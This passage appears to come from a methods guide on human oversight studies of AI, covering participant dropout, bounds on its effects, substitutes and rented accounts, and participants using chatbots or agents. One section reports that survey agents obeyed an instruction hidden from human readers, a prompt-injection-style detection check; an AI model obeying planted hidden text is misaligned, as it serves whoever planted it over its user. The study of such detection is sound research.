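| Left | 20 hurried | 20 careful |
| Finished | 50 careful, 30 hurried | 30 careful, 50 hurried |
| Average if everyone had finished | 70% | 70% |
| Average of those who finished | 72.5% | 67.5% |

The guidelines now seem to reduce accuracy by five points. Comparing the dropout rates would not reveal the problem, because both are exactly 20%.

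*The Pitfall of Experimenting on the Web* (Zhou and Fishbach, 2016) is the classic demonstration that dropout can produce a false result. In one of its online experiments, people who imagined applying eyeliner appeared to lose weight. Men were more likely to quit that version of the task, so the people who remained weighed less on average.

Researchers can look for this kind of bias by comparing the people who remain in each group. In the writing study, 53% of the final control group used AI every day, compared with 39% of the group with the extra controls. A gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in 80 comparisons, but the researchers list several characteristics, so one such gap is little cause for concern. Random assignment could have produced it before anyone left. Kewenig and colleagues adjusted their main results for how often people used AI, which deals with this particular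 difference. They could not adjust for patience or conscientiousness, which they did not measure directly.

The researchers also examined who missed the follow-up. Taken together, 26 characteristics did not significantly predict who was missing, although people who had written better first briefs were somewhat more likely to return. The researchers then filled in the missing memory results by multiple imputation, which predicts each missing value from the data people did supply and repeats this many times to reflect the uncertainty. This works if people with the same recorded characteristics were equally likely to return, regardless of how much they remembered. But people who had forgotten the briefs may have been less interested in a survey about them, and the researchers can't rule that out from the recorded data.

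### Why a non-significant test is weak reassurance

Researchers commonly test whether dropout rates differ between groups and proceed if the result is not significant. In the second persuasion experiment, 7.9% of the control group dropped out after assignment, compared with 10.3% of people who saw a general warning and 11.6% of those who also learned which way the AI would argue. The difference between the control group and this last group had a p-value of 0.064.

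If assignment was even, each group started with about 450 people. The difference of 3.7 percentage points then has a 95% interval from roughly zero to 7.6 points, so the data are compatible both with equal dropout and with the more specific warning doubling it. Even if the true dropout rates were 8% and 12%, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about half the time.

Orchinik and Rand reran their combined analysis without the more specific warning and found almost the same benefit, a 46% reduction in persuasion instead of 48%. This is a sensible check, but the general-warning group also lost slightly more people than the control group. The first experiment is more convincing because it found a benefit even though hardly anyone dropped out.

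Frantzi and colleagues coincidentally also obtained p = 0.064 when they compared dropout across their four groups. They concluded that dropout was not systematically related to the condition. That conclusion is too strong, because a p-value of 0.064 is, if anything, mild evidence of a difference. The final groups ranged from 137 to 164 people, and the smallest was the one whose AI argued that feminism had gone too far.

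Their better argument is based on the conversation logs. At most 55 of the 254 missing people had any conversation with the AI, so most of them can't have left because of its arguments. But some losses could occur only in the groups that were supposed to talk to it. The researchers removed 14 people because the AI received no response from them, two because a transcript was missing and one because the conversation was short and incoherent. A person with a poor connection could therefore be removed from a conversation group but stay in the control group. This would bias the result if such people tend to change their opinions more or less than others.

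A significance test is even less useful when few people leave. In wave 1 of the Upwork study, three people were missing. Even if all three had come from the same group of 35, an exact test would have given p = 0.24, so no split between the groups could have been significant.

### Calculating how much the missing people could matter

Instead of testing whether dropout differs, researchers can calculate how far the missing people could have changed the result. Worst-case bounds do this with almost no assumptions. Suppose that each of two groups starts with 100 evaluators. Under the old protocol, 90 finish with an average score of 70%. Under the new one, 95 finish with an average of 74%, so the new protocol appears to help by four points. The calculation has four steps:

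1. Give the ten people missing from the old protocol the lowest possible score, 0%, and then the highest, 100%. The group's average is 63% in the first case and 73% in the second.
2. Do the same for the five people missing from the new protocol. Their group's average is 70.3% or 75.3%.
3. Subtract the old protocol's highest average from the new protocol's lowest. The result, −2.7 points, is the lower bound on the effect.
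4. Subtract the old protocol's lowest average from the new protocol's highest. The result, 12.3 points, is the upper bound.

The interval is 15 points wide because 10% of one group and 5% of the other are missing and scores can span 100 points. Worst-case bounds are therefore informative only when few people leave. In the first persuasion experiment, where about 1% of each group left, the bounds are about two points apart, and the warning still reduces persuasion at both ends of the interval. In the second, the interval for the more specific warning is almost 20 points wide, while the estimated benefit was 3.5 points on the 100-point scale.

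#### Trimming bounds

Trimming bounds, also called Lee bounds after the economist David Lee, are usually much narrower. They assume that the protocol affects dropout in only one direction. In the example, anyone who would finish under the old protocol would also finish under the new one. Those who finish under the new protocol then include some people who would have left under the old one. Researchers can't identify these people, but they can estimate how many there are from the dropout rates.

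Here there are five extra people among the 95 who finished. The researcher first removes the five best scorers, assuming that they are the extra people. If those five averaged 95%, the remaining 90 average 72.8%, and the new protocol's benefit falls to 2.8 points. She then puts them back and removes the five worst scorers. If those five averaged 45%, the remaining 90 average 75.6%, and the benefit is 5.6 points. Apart from sampling error, the effect on people who would finish under either protocol lies between these two figures.

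The same calculation can be applied roughly to the second persuasion experiment. The published interval implies that changes in attitude had a standard deviation of about 25 points. If those changes were normally distributed, removing the extra 4% of the control group from the top or bottom of the distribution would put the benefit of the more specific warning between about 1.3 and 5.7 points. Dropout alone is therefore unlikely to have created the benefit, but it could have exaggerated it considerably.

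These bounds are valid only if the assumption about direction holds. In the example with careful and hurried evaluators, the guidelines made some people leave and kept others who would have left. Both groups lost 20%, so there would be nobody to trim and the bounds would reproduce the false five-point effect. When researchers suspect that a protocol affects dropout in both directions, they need the wider worst-case bounds or some information about why people left.

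### The three people missing from wave 1

Recchia and colleagues don't say when the three participants dropped out or which groups they were in. The calculations below assume that all three dropped out after random assignment and that each group started with 35 people.

Suppose that all three had received guidelines. The other 32 people in that group averaged 72%. The best score by anyone in the study, including the separate group without AI, was 43 out of 48, or 89.6%. If each missing person would have matched it, the group's average would have been

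(32 × 0.72 + 3 × 0.896) / 35 ≈ 0.735,

against 74% in the group without guidelines. The apparent harm would shrink from two points to half a point.

Other assumptions give quite different answers. The table uses 50% as the low score because guessing would produce that score and because it was the lowest score among the ten people who worked without AI.

| Group of the three missing people | Score each would have had | With guidelines | Without guidelines | Difference in points |
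|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | – | 72.0% | 74.0% | −2.0 |
| With guidelines | 89.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | −0.5 |
| With guidelines | 50% | 70.1% | 74.0% | −3.9 |
| Without guidelines | 89.6% | 72.0% | 75.3% | −3.3 |
| Without guidelines | 50% | 72.0% | 71.9% | +0.1 |

If the three came from both groups, the difference would fall between these extremes. The worst-case bounds, which assume scores of 0% and 100%, are wider, from about −8 to +4 points. But someone who never researched anything would be very unlikely to get all 48 two-option questions wrong.

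Rounding also matters here. With standard deviations of this size, a difference of exactly two points would not produce the reported p-value of 0.027, so the unrounded gap must have been between about 2.5 and 3 points. With that correction, every difference in the table is half a point to a full point more negative, and the guidelines would look slightly harmful in all four cases.

Trimming leads to a similar conclusion. If all three people left the same group and scores were roughly bell-shaped, the rounded averages would put the guidelines' effect between −3 and −1 points. The missing people could therefore easily have made the result lose its statistical significance, but they are unlikely to have hidden a benefit in wave 1.

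The three missing scores matter even less to the study's main finding. With both waves combined, each group has more than 50 people, so any plausible values for those scores could change the difference between groups by little more than one point, while the researchers were looking for an improvement of eight points.

The freelancers answered the 48 questions in random order, so someone who left after 20 had answered a random selection of them, and her partial score would be a fair but noisy estimate of her full score. If the three who dropped out left partway through, the researchers could include their answers instead of assuming extreme scores for them. Knowing when they left would also help, since quitting in the first hour suggests something different from quitting after three weeks.

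### Excluding people and replacing them

Researchers cause attrition themselves when they remove people who have already started the task. Replacing those people restores the planned sample size but may not restore the balance between groups, because the replacements may differ from those removed.

Recchia and colleagues replaced anyone in their Prolific experiment who averaged less than two minutes per question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong. They set these rules beforehand, but participants who saw the AI's arguments for both answers had more to read on every question. If reading the arguments counted towards the two minutes, a careless person might pass in that group and fail in the other. The time limit would then remove more careless people from the group without arguments, raise its average score and make the arguments look less useful.

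Exclusions are particularly risky when they depend on something the experiment is meant to change. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied 40 freelance developers who built web applications with AI tools of their choice. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers estimated how much of the work each developer had handed to the AI, and expected people to hand over more under time pressure. The average score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four (p = 0.018).

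Suppose researchers recruited 44 people for such a study and replaced four who had used no AI. Someone who uses no AI has an offloading score of zero by definition. If all four had been in the one-hour group, including them would reduce that group's average from 0.451 to 0.376 and roughly halve the difference between the groups. If all four had been in the four-hour group, including them would increase the difference to 0.194, so a reader would need to know which group they came from.

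Replacing people for unusual completion times causes a similar problem in this design, because the groups differ by time limit. A developer who finishes in 50 minutes is ordinary in one group and remarkably fast in the other. A single cut-off would remove different kinds of people from each group, and separate cut-offs would need a justification other than the scores.

Readers can't detect any of this from the final numbers. In Padmakumar and colleagues' study, each of the four programming tasks ended with exactly five people per time limit, which could have happened whether nobody dropped out or the researchers replaced a dozen people.

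Frantzi and colleagues report their exclusions in unusual detail, and the exclusions are hard to separate from voluntary dropout. Of the 41 people who finished but then withdrew their submissions on Prolific, ten did so at the researchers' request. Some had said only a sentence or two, and others had audio problems. A participant who says very little to an AI she disagrees with may be showing an effect of the experiment, so removing her could hide part of that effect.

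Exclusions are safer when they are based on what people do before random assignment. If researchers discover a serious problem later, they can keep everyone in the main analysis and report a second analysis that excludes the people concerned. They should also report how many participants they replaced in each group and why.

### Keeping people in the study

The most direct evidence on retention comes from the daily phone study, in which Turner and colleagues gave workers one of three pay schemes. Two paid flat rates of $0.88 and $1.13 per session. The third started at $0.40 and rose by $0.05 each session, so a worker who completed all 31 days earned almost the same as under the higher flat rate, just under $35.

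Rising pay is a promising but unproven way to reduce dropout. More people completed every day under the rising scheme than under the higher flat rate (p = 0.019) or the lower one (p = 0.014), but the average number of sessions did not differ significantly. The tests were one-sided, so they counted only differences in the predicted direction, and they were among a dozen comparisons. The groups may also have differed from the start. The researchers recruited equal numbers into the rising scheme and the higher flat rate, but after rejecting invalid submissions they had 44 people in one and 54 in the other.

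The rising scheme also disadvantages people who leave early. After 11 sessions, a worker on it had earned $7.25, compared with $12.30 for the same work at the higher flat rate. A completion bonus has a similar effect because it withholds part of the reward until the end. Withholding pay can pressure people who would prefer to withdraw. It may also keep people who have stopped caring about the work, which could harm an oversight study more than losing them would. An evaluator who accepts the AI's last 20 answers without reading them counts as retained but contributes little evidence about oversight.

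Paying for each session as people complete it avoids the pressure. Several workers in the daily study said they liked receiving their bonuses immediately. The writing study used a lottery to bring people back, and its 20 prizes came to just under £4 for each person who returned. A guaranteed £4 might have brought back more people at about the same cost per person, but the researchers did not compare the two.

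#### Reminders and what workers say about them

Turner and colleagues sent workers a notification at 9 a.m. and another at 7 p.m. if they had not finished. Submissions rose sharply in the ten minutes after each one, so the reminders clearly affected when people did the task. It is less clear whether the reminders kept anyone in the study. In a survey afterwards, 54% of respondents rated the notifications as important, but they did not complete significantly more sessions than the other respondents.

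A design fault may have increased dropout. The system scheduled the next day's reminders only after a worker submitted a session, so anyone who missed a day received no further reminders. The researchers recommend contacting these workers again. They also think some workers removed the app after the first session because they had not realised the study continued. Better instructions could prevent this.

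About 100 people answered the survey. They were generally satisfied with the pay under all three schemes. Only three respondents could describe the study's purpose, even though the information sheet began with it. People who enjoyed the study were probably more likely to answer, so the survey is weak evidence of why others left. A short exit question with a small payment for answering would reach more of them when they quit.

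#### Trial sessions and later assignment

A trial session lets people who dislike the work quit before their dropout can affect the comparison. The screening task in the Upwork study did this to some extent, and the low dropout afterwards is encouraging. But the study had no unscreened group for comparison, so the low dropout may not be due to the screening. A demanding trial also leaves a sample of unusually persistent people.

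In the voice study, both the conversations and the control group's recordings required a working microphone. If the researchers had run a simple trial of the microphone and application before assigning people to groups, most of the 199 people who never had a conversation might have left at that point. The loss after assignment could then have been closer to 8% than 29%. This estimate is optimistic because some of those people may have had other reasons to quit.

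Researchers should generally assign people to groups as late as they can. Orchinik and Rand asked all their opening questions before assigning anyone, so the 60 people who left the second experiment during those questions did not affect the comparison. People can still leave after assignment, once they see the protocol itself, which is when the differences between groups begin.

In studies with many questions, researchers can instead assign the protocol separately for each question. An evaluator who leaves halfway has then answered questions under both protocols, so her carefulness affects both averages. But she may carry habits from one protocol to the other. For example, someone who has learned from guidelines to check the AI's definitions may keep checking them when the guidelines are gone, which would make the guidelines look less useful than they are.

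Researchers who penalize leaving early should consider that a tired freelancer might pass her work to someone else instead. If her contract pays a large bonus for completing all 48 questions, she can pay another person to finish them and keep most of the bonus. The study would then record no dropout, even though the person it recruited had left.

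## When another person does the work

People who accept paid online work sometimes give it to someone else, with or without permission. At least one freelancer in the Upwork study by Recchia and colleagues did so under terms that allowed it. Other workers secretly share, rent or sell their accounts. A substitute can distort a study whether or not the researchers know about the change, but if they know, they can ask for the substitute's consent and background and account for the change in their analysis.

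### What the platforms allow

Upwork lets freelancers subcontract only if the client agrees, and advises them to discuss this at the start of a contract. Freelancers may not subcontract work that requires a professional licence. A subcontractor has to work outside the freelancer's account, because Upwork forbids anyone else from logging in.

Upwork's policy used to be less strict. An older user agreement, which Upwork staff quoted on its forum, let freelancers delegate work on fixed-price contracts, although the staff asked them to tell the client. On hourly contracts, freelancers could not bill for hours that someone else had worked, according to a staff reply in another forum thread, *Outsourcing*. Recchia and colleagues gave permission and paid by the question, so delegation would probably have been acceptable under either policy.

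Prolific has a formal procedure for using a substitute. After accepting a study but before starting it, a participant can ask the support team to approve another person, who then completes the study on the participant's account. The participant must check that the substitute is an adult, meets the study's eligibility criteria, and would give the same answers as the participant to Prolific's demographic questions.

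Mechanical Turk was the strictest of the three until it closed. Under its *Participation Agreement*, workers could not let anyone else perform tasks on their accounts and could not register with several Amazon accounts.

| Platform | Giving the work to someone else | Letting someone else use the account | Selling the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork | Allowed with the client's consent | Forbidden | Forbidden |
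| Prolific | Allowed with approval for each study, with a few studies excluded | Allowed for an approved substitute | Forbidden |
| Mechanical Turk, until September 2026 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden in effect, since a buyer could not use the account |

In its guidance for researchers, Prolific promises that each submission comes from "a unique, verified individual" and that nobody can share an account. But its published conditions for substitutes don't include an identity check. A substitute may apparently have her own Prolific account, so one person could take the same study twice unless its eligibility criteria prevent this. Filtering by approval rate doesn't screen substitutes, because the rate describes the account holder's past work.

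Informal help is harder to classify. Suppose a freelancer asks her brother, a solicitor, about one of the contract law questions. She hasn't obviously subcontracted anything, but her answer partly reflects his knowledge, which the experiment needs evaluators to lack. Mechanical Turk required workers to use their "independent judgment", which seems to rule out copying his answer but perhaps not asking him what a term means. Researchers who allow web searches should also explain whether participants may ask people they know.

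### Shared, rented and sold accounts

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the social effects of algorithms, reports in its investigation *Scams and Shadow Workers* that family members sometimes take turns on a single account. It gives no figures, so it is unclear how common this is. An oversight experiment could therefore record two relatives with quite different abilities as one evaluator.

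The investigation mostly concerns rented and sold accounts at firms that recruit people to train AI models. Its main example is Outlier, a platform owned by the data-labelling firm Scale AI. Outlier pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Europe or North America earns more than one registered in Kenya. The owner of a higher-paying account can let someone in a poorer country use it and split the pay. When the reporters advertised for workers and offered 40% of an account's earnings, one Kenyan applicant replied that a Canadian owner gave him 50%. Applicants said they hid their location with residential proxies, which made them appear to be using a home internet connection in another country.

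The investigation is good evidence that people offer accounts for sale, but weaker evidence of how many are sold. One dealer claimed to get ten false accounts ready for work each day, but dealers have a reason to exaggerate. The reporters paid another dealer $100 for an account and never received it. They also stopped a test registration before uploading an identity document, so they did not learn whether Outlier would have caught the fraud. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI-training accounts, according to a summary on the news aggregator Briefly. Fortune (2025) describes a similar trade in accounts for Uber and DoorDash drivers.

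None of this reporting concerns an oversight experiment, but dealers also offered Prolific accounts, and oversight researchers hire through data-labelling firms. The risk that another person does the work is probably smallest where researchers know the participants, as in the New York University debate study.

Someone who rents an account may be more capable than its owner. One of the Kenyan applicants, for example, offered skills in mathematics, chemistry and biology. A labelling firm might be pleased with his work, but an oversight study that needs non-specialists would have recruited the wrong evaluator.

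### What a substitute changes in a study

Suppose a freelancer passes the screening task for the Upwork study, enrols, and gives the work to her cousin. The researchers chose her because she had been prompt, committed and co-operative, but they don't know how carefully he works. Her answers about her background may not be true of him either. If he is a solicitor and she has no legal experience, the researchers will model a lawyer's answers as a layperson's. This would probably have made little difference in the Upwork study, where experience had no significant association with performance. But in a study that excluded lawyers, he would have taken part despite being ineligible.

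Consent is a separate problem. The freelancer read the information sheet and gave written consent, but the recordings show her cousin's screen. She can't consent on his behalf, and he may not know he is taking part in research.

Before-and-after measures can go badly wrong if the two people share a question. Say the freelancer enters a first guess of 50%, then leaves the research and the final answer to her cousin. He would have put 80% on the right option before any research, and he finishes at 85%. His true gain in log-odds is

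ln(0.85/0.15) − ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 0.35,

but the study records a gain from 0 to 1.73, about five times as large. Most of the apparent benefit is the difference between two people. If they changed over only between questions, each gain would belong to one person. The same problem can affect studies with several sessions, such as the one in which people wrote briefs and answered a memory survey three days later. Someone who never saw the briefs would seem to have forgotten them.

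One person may also appear in the data more than once. Suppose five of the 53 freelancers in the group without guidelines hire people who are also working in the group with guidelines. These substitutes have already researched the same questions and can reuse their answers. If the guidelines actually raised accuracy by eight points, the comparison would show a gain of only about 7.2 points, because five people in the group without guidelines would have benefited from them too.

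Duplicates within one group don't dilute the effect in this way, but they make the result less certain than it looks. Suppose one person does the work for five of the 53 participants and gets the same score each time. The group then contains 49 different evaluators, one of whom is counted five times. The standard error of the group's average score is about 17% larger than it would be with 53 different people. A standard test would not account for this increase because it treats all participants as independent.

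### How far substitutes could move the Upwork result

The effect of substitutes on a group's average accuracy is simple to calculate:

change in average = *k* × *d* / *n*.

Here *k* is the number of substitutes, *n* is the size of the group, and *d* is the average difference between a substitute's accuracy and what the enrolled freelancer would have scored. If the 106 people in the Upwork study divided evenly into two groups, *n* is 53.

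The highest and lowest scores in the study give a generous value for *d*. These were 0.896 and 0.500, both from the separate group of ten people who worked without AI. If one substitute differed from the enrolled freelancer by that much, the group's average would change by

(0.896 − 0.500) / 53 ≈ 0.0075,

or three-quarters of a percentage point. A realistic figure is much smaller. Scores in the main study had a standard deviation of about five points, so two evaluators picked at random would typically differ by about six points. One such substitution would move the average by roughly a tenth of a point. The delegation that Recchia and colleagues report therefore can't have affected their main conclusion.

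Several substitutes could matter more in a smaller group. In wave 1, the groups had about 33 people each, and the group with guidelines scored two points lower. If each substitute scored 20 points below the person they replaced, three would produce a gap of 1.8 points and four would produce 2.4. The guidelines group would therefore need four more such substitutes than the other group to account for the whole two-point gap. The unrounded gap was probably a little larger, which would take about five.

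The table compares this with the number of substitutes needed to hide the eight-point benefit the study was designed to detect. Across both waves, the guidelines group scored about one point lower than the comparison group, so substitutes would have had to lower its average by about nine points.

| What substitutes would have to do | Group size | Gap between each substitute and the person replaced | Substitutes needed |
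|---|---|---|---|
| Create a two-point gap in wave 1 | 33 | 20 points | 4 |
| Create a two-point gap in wave 1 | 33 | 6 points | 11 |
| Hide an eight-point benefit | 53 | 20 points | 24 |
| Hide an eight-point benefit | 53 | 6 points | Impossible, even with 53 |

A 20-point gap is large for this study, equal to almost ten of the 48 questions, or four standard deviations. But nobody screened the substitutes, so they might vary more than the enrolled freelancers did. Scores also varied much more among the ten people without AI, so a substitute who ignored the AI's answers could have done unusually well or badly.

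#### Why "at least one" is a lower bound

Recchia and colleagues report that "at least one" participant delegated the work. The true number could be higher, depending on how likely the researchers were to find out. If they would learn of one delegation in four, and ten of the 106 freelancers had used substitutes, they would still have found one or none about a quarter of the time. Ten substitutes would be enough to create the wave 1 gap if four or five of them did poor work and were in the same group, although that would take some bad luck.

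Random assignment makes such an imbalance unlikely unless the protocol encourages delegation. It might, since freelancers with guidelines had more to read for the same basic pay, and in wave 1 they had to fit that reading into their twenty minutes. There is no evidence that they delegated more often, but researchers could find out by having freelancers report substitutes and comparing the counts for each group.

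### The case for allowing substitutes

Letting participants send substitutes can keep a study complete when someone falls ill or finds other work. Wave 1 of the Upwork study lost three of its 70 participants, and might have lost more if substitutes had been banned. Allowing substitutes also suits freelance work, where clients often care more about the result than about who produced it. In the United Kingdom, where the study's freelancers were based, courts treat a genuine right to send a substitute as evidence that someone is self-employed.

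Whether the substitute's answers are useful depends on what the researchers want to estimate. A company that plans to buy evaluations from freelancers may want to know how accurate the delivered work is, whoever does it. The substitute's score is then a good observation, provided that the company would also allow substitutes. It might not, especially if the model being checked is confidential.

If researchers want to know how well carefully screened evaluators use a protocol, they can't learn from a substitute's score how the enrolled freelancer would have done. If no one reports the substitution, the complete dataset is slightly misleading because it lacks the visible gap that a dropout would have left.

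Researchers could keep most of the benefits by allowing substitutes on a few conditions. The freelancer would name the substitute in advance, and the substitute would complete the screening task, give consent and answer the background questions. Nobody already in the study could be a substitute. The two could switch only between questions, and the researchers would record where they did. The main analysis could then keep everyone in their assigned group, and a second analysis could leave out the substitutes' answers. Relying on the second analysis alone would be risky because freelancers might delegate more under one protocol than the other, and removing the substitutes' answers would then bias the comparison, as differential attrition does.

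These conditions take time to administer. If they are too demanding, freelancers may delegate the work without telling the researchers. The screening task should therefore be short, and the researchers should pay the substitute for completing it.

### Checking who did the work

Researchers running an oversight study mainly need to know that the same person took part throughout, and they rarely need that person's legal name. They can often check that it was the same person without collecting identity documents, which helps protect participants' privacy.

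#### Identity documents and face scans

A document check at registration can catch invented people and some duplicate accounts, but it doesn't identify who works on the account later. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting any work. The real owner can still pass that check and then rent out the account by handing over the password.

Later face scans make selling an account harder, because the buyer's face won't match the owner's. They are less effective against renting, because the owner still earns a share and so has a strong incentive to take the scan. Prolific sets strict time limits for its scans and freezes the accounts of people who miss them, so an owner who is hard to reach may get caught. It also looks for suspicious logins and devices. This could reveal a worker in another country, but a relative using the owner's laptop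 would be much harder to notice.

These checks require workers to trust companies with sensitive information. According to DeleteMe, a company that sells privacy services, Outlier may share the data it collects with its parent company, advertising networks and law enforcement. Researchers on Prolific see only pseudonymised identifiers. A platform could also scan a worker's face at the screening task and again during the study, then tell the researchers only whether the two scans matched.

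#### Video

A short video call at the start and another at an unannounced time would show whether the same person answered both calls, but not who answered the study's questions in between. Calls also reveal a participant's face and perhaps her home, which is a lot to ask of someone who joined anonymously. They may also affect the results. In Almog's Prolific experiment, people relied less on the AI when they expected to meet a researcher who knew how much they had used it. Whoever makes an identity call should therefore have no access to the participant's answers, and should tell her so.

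Continuous webcam recording would detect more substitutes, but it would produce about sixteen hours of footage for an evaluator with 48 questions, possibly with family members in the background. That seems hard to justify when one substitute typically changes the study's average by a tenth of a point.

Researchers who already collect screen recordings could check for a substitute by comparing a minute from each freelancer's first recording with a minute from the last, looking for a different computer or a different name in the browser. For 106 people, this would take about three and a half hours. A new laptop would cause a false alarm, and the check would miss a substitute who had worked from the beginning. Screen recordings can expose private messages, so researchers should warn participants to close them before recording starts.

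#### Repeated short tests

Researchers could instead repeat a short version of the screening task during the study and look for a sudden change in performance. This is much less intrusive, but short tests are noisy. Suppose honest participants get 80% of such questions right, and the researchers investigate anyone who scores six or less out of ten. They would investigate about 12% of honest participants, or roughly 13 of 106. A substitute who gets 60% right would be investigated about 62% of the time, and one as able as the enrolled freelancer would pass as often as the freelancer would.

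A low score should therefore lead to a conversation, not to exclusion or lost pay. Repeating a few background questions may be more useful, because a substitute who hasn't been briefed could easily give a different degree subject or number of years in a profession. The researchers already hold this information, so asking again intrudes little on participants' privacy.

The least intrusive method is to ask. After paying everyone, researchers could ask whether another person answered any of the questions, and which ones, and promise that the answer won't affect feedback or future work. Someone who rented out an account would probably lie, but a freelancer who had permission to delegate would have little reason to.

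## When an AI system does the work

A freelancer can also hand off her work to an AI system, which is cheaper than paying another person and needs no briefing. Recchia and colleagues banned generative AI in their Upwork study and required screen recordings, but they don't report how many freelancers broke the ban. Studies of shorter online tasks give some idea of how common such AI use is.

### How often participants use AI

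The largest recent keystroke study found a rate of AI use on Prolific of about 9%. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues logged the keystrokes of 928 participants in three studies between May and July 2025. Their software flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of the answer. The researchers then checked each flagged answer by hand against the recorded keystrokes to see whether the person could have typed it.

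This method detects any outsourced text, so some of the 9% may have got their answers from a friend. The flagged participants were also more than twice as likely as the others to share a location with another participant, which might mean that some of them worked through proxies. These studies tried to deter AI use, so the rate could easily be higher in studies that don't.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found a similar rate on Prolific and a much higher one on Mechanical Turk. In July and August 2025, the researchers gave people a five-minute survey about drones and privacy that included several questions with written answers. They suspected AI use if someone copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted at least once per written question, or admitted using AI. These rules flagged four of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical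 Turk (84%), although everyone had an approval rate above 98%.

The Prolific sample had only 50 people, so its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 19%. The Mechanical Turk rate is still far higher, but 41% of the accounts there had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have belonged to separate people. Mechanical Turk has now closed, so its rate matters mainly for older studies, though not for the one-round debate experiment by Parrish and colleagues, who published their results months before ChatGPT appeared.

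Earlier estimates of AI use on Prolific were higher, but the task was better suited to chatbots. In 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked 161 workers to summarise scientific abstracts and did not mention AI (*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, 2025). Using a text classifier, they estimated AI use at 33% to 35%. A few weeks earlier, some of the same researchers had estimated it at 33% to 46% on Mechanical Turk. The lower rates in 2025 are not good evidence that workers have become more scrupulous, because the tasks, warnings and detection methods all differed.

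| Study | Platform and date | Task | Evidence of AI use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, first study | Mechanical Turk, 2023 | Summarising abstracts | Text classifier and keystrokes | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, second study | Prolific, 2023 | Summarising abstracts | Text classifier | 33–35% |
| Almog and colleagues | Prolific, November 2024 | Captioning 20 photographs | Pasting | 10% of captions with a human grader, 20% with an AI grader |
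| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, May–July 2025 | Three studies with written answers | Keystrokes and pasting, checked by hand | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | Survey on drones | Copying, pasting and admission | 8% in five-minute version, 2% in ten-minute version |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, July–August 2025 | Survey on drones | Copying, pasting and admission | 84% |

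AI use can be much more common in individual studies. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions to its researchers' own studies. Some participants submitted sentences such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Xu and Malkin treat the 45% as an upper bound because they understand it to count everyone who copied or pasted text.

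None of the studies in the table recruited on Upwork or asked for hours of careful checking. Upwork freelancers may use AI more freely, since many of the clients Hwang and colleagues surveyed encourage it. But a freelancer with an $840 contract has more to lose if a client catches her using it.

### Agents that complete whole studies

An AI agent can read a survey page and click through it for a worker, who would have to do both herself if she only consulted a chatbot. The agent combines a language model with software that shows the model the page and carries out its clicks and typing. In early 2026, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues had nine agents complete a survey 40 times each (*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, 2026). Three ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only electricity. The others cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey. Human participants had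 received £0.75 for the same survey, so several of the agents could have earned their owners a profit.

The published results imply that three checks together would have caught all nine agents on every run, though no single check did. Logging attempts to paste caught two of the agents every time, and Google's reCAPTCHA score caught another two. The third check was an instruction that the researchers had hidden from human readers, which the remaining five agents always obeyed. This is encouraging, but the researchers had not tuned the agents to evade the checks, as someone determined to cheat would.

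Estimates vary on how many agents take part in studies. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. Even the Mechanical Turk cases looked more like scripted bots than language models.

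Prolific funded this research and employs two of the researchers, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data*, which covered an earlier version. Prolific also built the main detection tool. In a test, the tool correctly classified 125 surveys by agents and 124 by people. The result is impressive, but the test used only five agents, so we can't tell from it how often the tool would miss others. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that agents can pass as survey respondents, objected that outsiders can't verify the claims because Prolific hasn't released the tool.

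Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026) obtained much higher figures in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed their tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If the tests caught every agent and had the same false-alarm rate online, AI agents would make up about 4% to 40% of participants, depending on the platform. But people probably pay more attention in front of a researcher than at home, so the false-alarm rate online could be well above 2.4%, and some of the apparent agents may have been careless humans.

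AI agents sometimes refuse to take part in surveys. Xu and Malkin tried their survey on three commercial agents in February 2026. Gemini refused in all 90 attempts. Claude completed about half of the ordinary surveys but refused all 30 that included a request not to use AI. Perplexity still completed seven of its 30 attempts at that version. When Claude and Perplexity completed a survey, they nearly always disclosed that an AI had filled it in. These results depend on the safeguards of particular products, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer can choose one without those safeguards.

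For now, human participants who privately use a chatbot seem a larger concern for oversight research than fully automated participants, especially where researchers hire people individually and collect screen recordings.

### How detection works and how often it fails

A text classifier learns from examples of human and AI writing, then estimates the probability that an AI wrote a new text. Veselovsky and colleagues had unusually good examples to train on, with human summaries written before ChatGPT and AI summaries for the same kind of task. They then checked the classifier's labels against whether each summary contained pasted text, which the classifier had not used. It labelled 55% of the summaries with pasted text as AI-written, and 9% of the others. This supports the overall estimate, but it doesn't justify accusing any one worker, because nobody knows how many of those labels were wrong.

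Classifiers can fail badly in other settings. *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and Singla, 2025) found that text-only detectors and human readers performed close to chance, while typing patterns gave a strong signal. Xu and Malkin had more success with human readers. The rules on copying, pasting and admission had also flagged 80% of the participants their two readers suspected. However, the readers cleared 11 people whom the rules had flagged, and with no record of who used AI, it is impossible to tell which method was right.

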